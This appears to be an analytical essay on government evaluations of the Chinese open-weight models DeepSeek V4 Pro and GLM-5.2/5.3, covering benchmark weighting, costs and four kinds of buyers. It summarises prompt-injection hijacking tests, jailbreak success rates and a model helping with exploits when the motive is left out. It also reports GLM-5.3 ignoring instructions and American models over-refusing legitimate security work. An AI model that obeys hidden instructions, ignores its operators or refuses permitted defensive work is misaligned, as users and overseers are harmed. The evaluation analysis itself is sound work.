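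A large difference in odds can also produce a small difference in average scores. Suppose V4 Pro solves 99% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 1% of those in the hard half, for an average of 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 on every task would raise the average only to about 56%. This may be one reason why the percentages in CAISI's results look closer than the headline ratio suggests. On the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds were about five times V4 Pro's.

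Another reason may be that each model gets a single ability score, as if its lead were the same in every subject. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 34 percentage points on a private software test, but the two tied on one of the maths tests. CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. A buyer who needs a model for only one subject should still look at that subject's scores.

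The same lag in months can correspond to different gaps in points. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as V4 Pro did, and Opus 4.6, at 999, was the best model in February, then the American frontier rose about 200 points in six months and another 260 in the next two. A model two months behind in April would then have faced a larger gap than a model six months behind in February. The disagreement about V4 Pro also looks smaller in points. DeepSeek's tests imply that V4 Pro equals Opus 4.6, while CAISI's tests put V4 Pro 199 points behind, which gives Opus 4.6 about three times the odds of success.

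### Objections to CAISI's tests, and some replies

CAISI keeps the tasks private in one of its tests, PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, where they scored 74% and 79%. Because V4 Pro trailed by more on the private test, a sceptic might reasonably want to see the questions.

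CAISI keeps some tests private to prevent contamination, which happens when questions from public tests end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more useful. But the contrast between the two tests isn't good evidence that DeepSeek's V4 Pro benefited from contamination, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI estimates has about the same overall ability, fell from 73% on the public test to 41% on the private one, PortBench. The simplest explanation is that PortBench is harder and that scores drop more for weaker models from either country.

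CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. This safeguard is important but limited, because an evaluator can commit to a suite in advance and still have a good idea of which country's models it will favour. By the time it tested V4 Pro, CAISI knew from its first DeepSeek evaluation that the company's models were weakest at software and hacking, and each of these counts for a fifth of the total. There are good reasons to include both, since companies buy models to write code and governments worry about hacking.

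DeepSeek had more freedom to choose its tests. A developer can run many tests and publish only the scores that favor its model, and every published score can still be accurate. In September, DeepSeek again reported results level with the best American models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its new model scored 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software test DeepSeek chose, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leads that small are weak evidence that DeepSeek's model is better.

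CAISI tried to test V4 Pro fairly by using the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check for mistakes. It also gave every model the same agent software and comparable token budgets. This makes the scores easier to compare, but may understate the abilities of a model that works better with its developer's own tools. V4 Pro's hacking score is also less reliable because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

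On balance, CAISI's result is the better guide to V4 Pro's general ability, because DeepSeek could have chosen tests to suit its result and CAISI did not. But few buyers would weight abilities exactly as CAISI does. CAISI's draft guidance, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has evaluators define their objective and select benchmarks before running any test. A hospital, a bank and a university would define different objectives, so none of them should assume that an eight-month lag applies to its own work.

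### One model for the cost comparison

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it had ruled out the others for doing significantly worse on public tests or charging significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The filter makes sense for a buyer choosing among cheap models of similar ability. But it also removes the expensive models that matched V4 Pro in DeepSeek's results, so it leaves out how much a customer would save by switching from one of them. UK AISI made that kind of comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, using hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. This comparison and CAISI's cover only tasks that both models solved, so they exclude what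 a user would spend on failed attempts.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the work. At the prices CAISI listed in May, V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for text that the service had already stored. A law firm that sends in a million tokens of new documents and gets back 100,000 tokens of summaries would pay about $2.09 for V4 Pro and $1.20 for GPT-5.4 mini. A coding agent that reads half a million new tokens, rereads 20 million stored ones and writes 100,000 would cost about $1.51 with V4 Pro and $2.33 with GPT-5.4 mini.

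### Reweighting the published scores

Readers can test how much CAISI's weights matter by averaging its published scores in different ways. The table first averages the benchmark scores within each subject. For example, V4 Pro scored 74% and 44% on the software benchmarks, so its software average is 59%. The last three rows then combine the subject averages.

| | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
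| Hacking | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| Software | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| Natural sciences | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| All five subjects, equal weights | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| Without abstract reasoning | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Mathematics and sciences only | 89.2 | 87.6 |

With equal weights, V4 Pro's average is (32 + 59 + 82 + 46 + 96.3) / 5, or 63.1, and Opus 4.6 leads by nearly eight points. If only mathematics and the sciences count, V4 Pro leads by 1.6 points. The penultimate row leaves out abstract reasoning, as CAISI itself later did in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That would have cut Opus 4.6's lead by about a third.

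If mathematics and the sciences split one share of the weight equally and the other three subjects split the rest, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 only when the first share is above about 90%. On these scores, most buyers who want any coding or hacking done would still prefer Opus 4.6.

Even for a maths tutoring company, the reversal is weak evidence that V4 Pro is better. The three maths tests have 143 problems in total, and V4 Pro leads by about three problems. The error margins that NIST later published imply an uncertainty of about one point in V4 Pro's average for the two subjects. If the uncertainty for Opus 4.6 is similar, chance could easily explain a lead of 1.6 points. The wording of the prompt can change scores by more than that. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied lowered maths scores by 5% to 10%.

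Averaging percentages also isn't the same as rerunning CAISI's statistical model with new weights, and it gives a lot of influence to maths tests on which both models score near the maximum. The exercise shows that the order depends on the weights, but it doesn't produce a better ranking. The tutoring company could reasonably treat the two models as equal and choose on price or reliability.

### GLM-5.2 through four users' eyes

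The published evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost, so it is little help to a buyer worried about hijacking or misuse. CAISI (2026) measured more in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it finished in July, three weeks after the model's release. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, in general ability and to Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking ability. The developer and the evaluator disagreed again, as Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

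Suppose four users read the assessment. A state fears that strangers will misuse the model, a hospital fears that someone will hijack its AI agent, a firm fears losing access to its model, and a defender wants to find flaws in software before attackers do.

| Fact about GLM-5.2 | State | Hospital | Firm | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hacking ability | Danger | Danger if someone hijacks the agent | Little effect | Benefit |
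| No refusals when developing exploits | Danger | Little effect | Little effect | Benefit |
| No successful hijacking by public attacks | Little effect | Benefit | Benefit if it uses agents | Benefit if it uses agents |
| Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy | Danger | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |

The risk formula from the first section would be enough for the state, but the defender also needs to count what the model can do for its owner. An evaluator who combined these facts into one safety score would have to decide whether hacking ability counts for or against the model, and either choice would mislead some users.

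### The state that fears strangers

The state should look first at exploit development, because that step turns a known flaw into a weapon. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. The joint UK AISI and US CAISI report on Kimi K3, published the same month, gives GLM-5.2 24%. The American models were more capable, but CAISI had switched off filters that are normally on in their public versions.

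GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But NIST also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused during ten exploit-development tasks, which had no openly malicious wording and could each run to 300 messages. An attacker can therefore get help by leaving out the motive, and anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals altogether.

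The biology results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed set of wrong instructions would therefore count as a dangerous answer, even though it might not help a terrorist.

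Price matters to the state too, because a cheap attack is easier to repeat. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 tended to stall about a third of the way through, so its lower price did not make it the better attacker.

GLM-5.3, released in August, gave the state more reason to worry. In September, CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues recount. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, had reported a similar improvement in the model card for *GLM-5.3*.

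The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Counting attacks completed at least once is sensible for a state whose attackers can keep trying, but it would be a poor measure for a company that wanted to know how often the model could finish a job.

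In simulated tests by Anthropic's researchers, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. That is true of people who use GLM-5.3 through a website or lack the skill to alter it. Stronger refusals would at most have inconvenienced a skilled group that runs its own copy.

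### The hospital with an AI agent

A hospital that wants an agent to read its email should care more about hijacking than about exploits. CAISI tests for hijacking in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination of four malicious tasks and these three hiding places, the testers found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of cases, then tried that attack on another set, which imitates an attacker who practises first.

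None of those attacks worked on GLM-5.2, so the hospital has some protection against criminals who copy methods from the internet. A determined attacker would develop a new attack. The closed American models withstood CAISI's automated search for new attacks for longer, but this is weaker evidence because the search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

An agent with a score of zero may still be vulnerable to hijacking. If no attack succeeds in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A hospital that received 1,000 malicious emails a year could lose control of its agent up to about 30 times. It should therefore require a person to approve any costly or irreversible action, whichever model it buys.

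The hospital also has to check that it would run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, and NIST warns that results may differ for versions that other companies host, especially on security. For these tests, CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2 but left the American companies' filters on, which matches what a customer would get by default. A hospital with a good technical team might narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

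Hacking ability is a drawback for this buyer too. An attacker who hijacks a weak agent might get it to forward some emails, but a more capable agent could look for ways into other machines. The hospital also shouldn't assume that GLM-5.3 is as hard to hijack as GLM-5.2, because all of its improvements came from further training, which can also change how a model treats instructions. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. That matters to the hospital because deleting a patient's record is just as dangerous when the agent does it on its own initiative as when a criminal orders it.

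### The firm that fears losing access

UK AISI says an open-weight model offers "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". The firm can host the model privately, send no data back to the developer and keep the version it has tested its products on. The state worries about this permanence because nobody can take the model back from a criminal either.

CAISI's scale helps estimate what the firm would give up. Suppose the firm can use either V4 Pro or GPT-5.5, but not both, and wants to complete as many tasks as possible in a year. If V4 Pro solves 90% of the firm's tasks, GPT-5.5 should solve about 99%, but only while it is available. GPT-5.5 would have to be unavailable for about 34 days for V4 Pro to complete more tasks. If the work is so hard that V4 Pro solves only 10% of it, GPT-5.5 would have to be unavailable for about 305 days.

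The interruption to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June lasted less than three weeks. By this count, a firm that expected one such interruption every year should still prefer the stronger closed model, even for easy work. But the count gives every failure equal weight, and a payroll company can recover more easily from a few errors each day than from three weeks in which nobody is paid.

The firm could use GPT-5.5 day to day and keep V4 Pro ready as a backup. The eight-month lag would then matter much less, because the backup would do about as well as GPT-5, the kind of model many firms had relied on the previous autumn. V4 Pro is cheap to run, so the main cost would be keeping hardware available and testing the switch.

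### The defender looking for software flaws

GLM-5.2 seems to have been closer to the frontier at defensive work than at building attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. But it scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

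GLM-5.2's lack of refusals counts against it in CAISI's assessment but is a selling point for this user. Hugging Face chose the model to investigate its break-in for that reason. The company's staff needed to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and they complained that the American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face also saw a benefit in running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, because it didn't have to send the attacker's data to anyone else, according to The Stack.

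Other defenders have had the same trouble. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis, which is why Krell still used Opus 4.6 for security work. An older model would be more useful to a user like Krell than a better one that refuses the work.

A defender can adjust CAISI's scores to account for the tasks that a model's filters block. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the problems in CAISI's hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. If the filters blocked more than about 44% of a defender's tasks, the defender would finish more of them with GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.8, which solved 48.4%, the break-even point is about 19%. Both estimates assume that the filters block easy and hard tasks equally often. A defender can measure the real rate by running a week of ordinary work through the filtered model and GLM-5.2.

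Companies can also give trusted defenders special access. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders with such access have less need for an open-weight model, but a small software project that no company has invited might have no better option.

GLM-5.3 is even more useful to such a project. The flaws Z.ai reported at the model's launch affected 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these flaws, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The improvement that alarmed the state therefore also helped the defender, if someone fixed the flaws before an attacker found them.

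Defenders may even have a reason to use the attackers' model when a stronger one is available. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's model would find 30 of them. If a defender uses a different model and repairs 30 flaws unrelated to the attacker's selection, about nine of the attacker's flaws would be removed and 21 would remain. If the defender uses the same model and it finds 27 of the same 30, only three remain. Three flaws may still be enough for an intruder, so a defender who can get the stronger model should run that as well.
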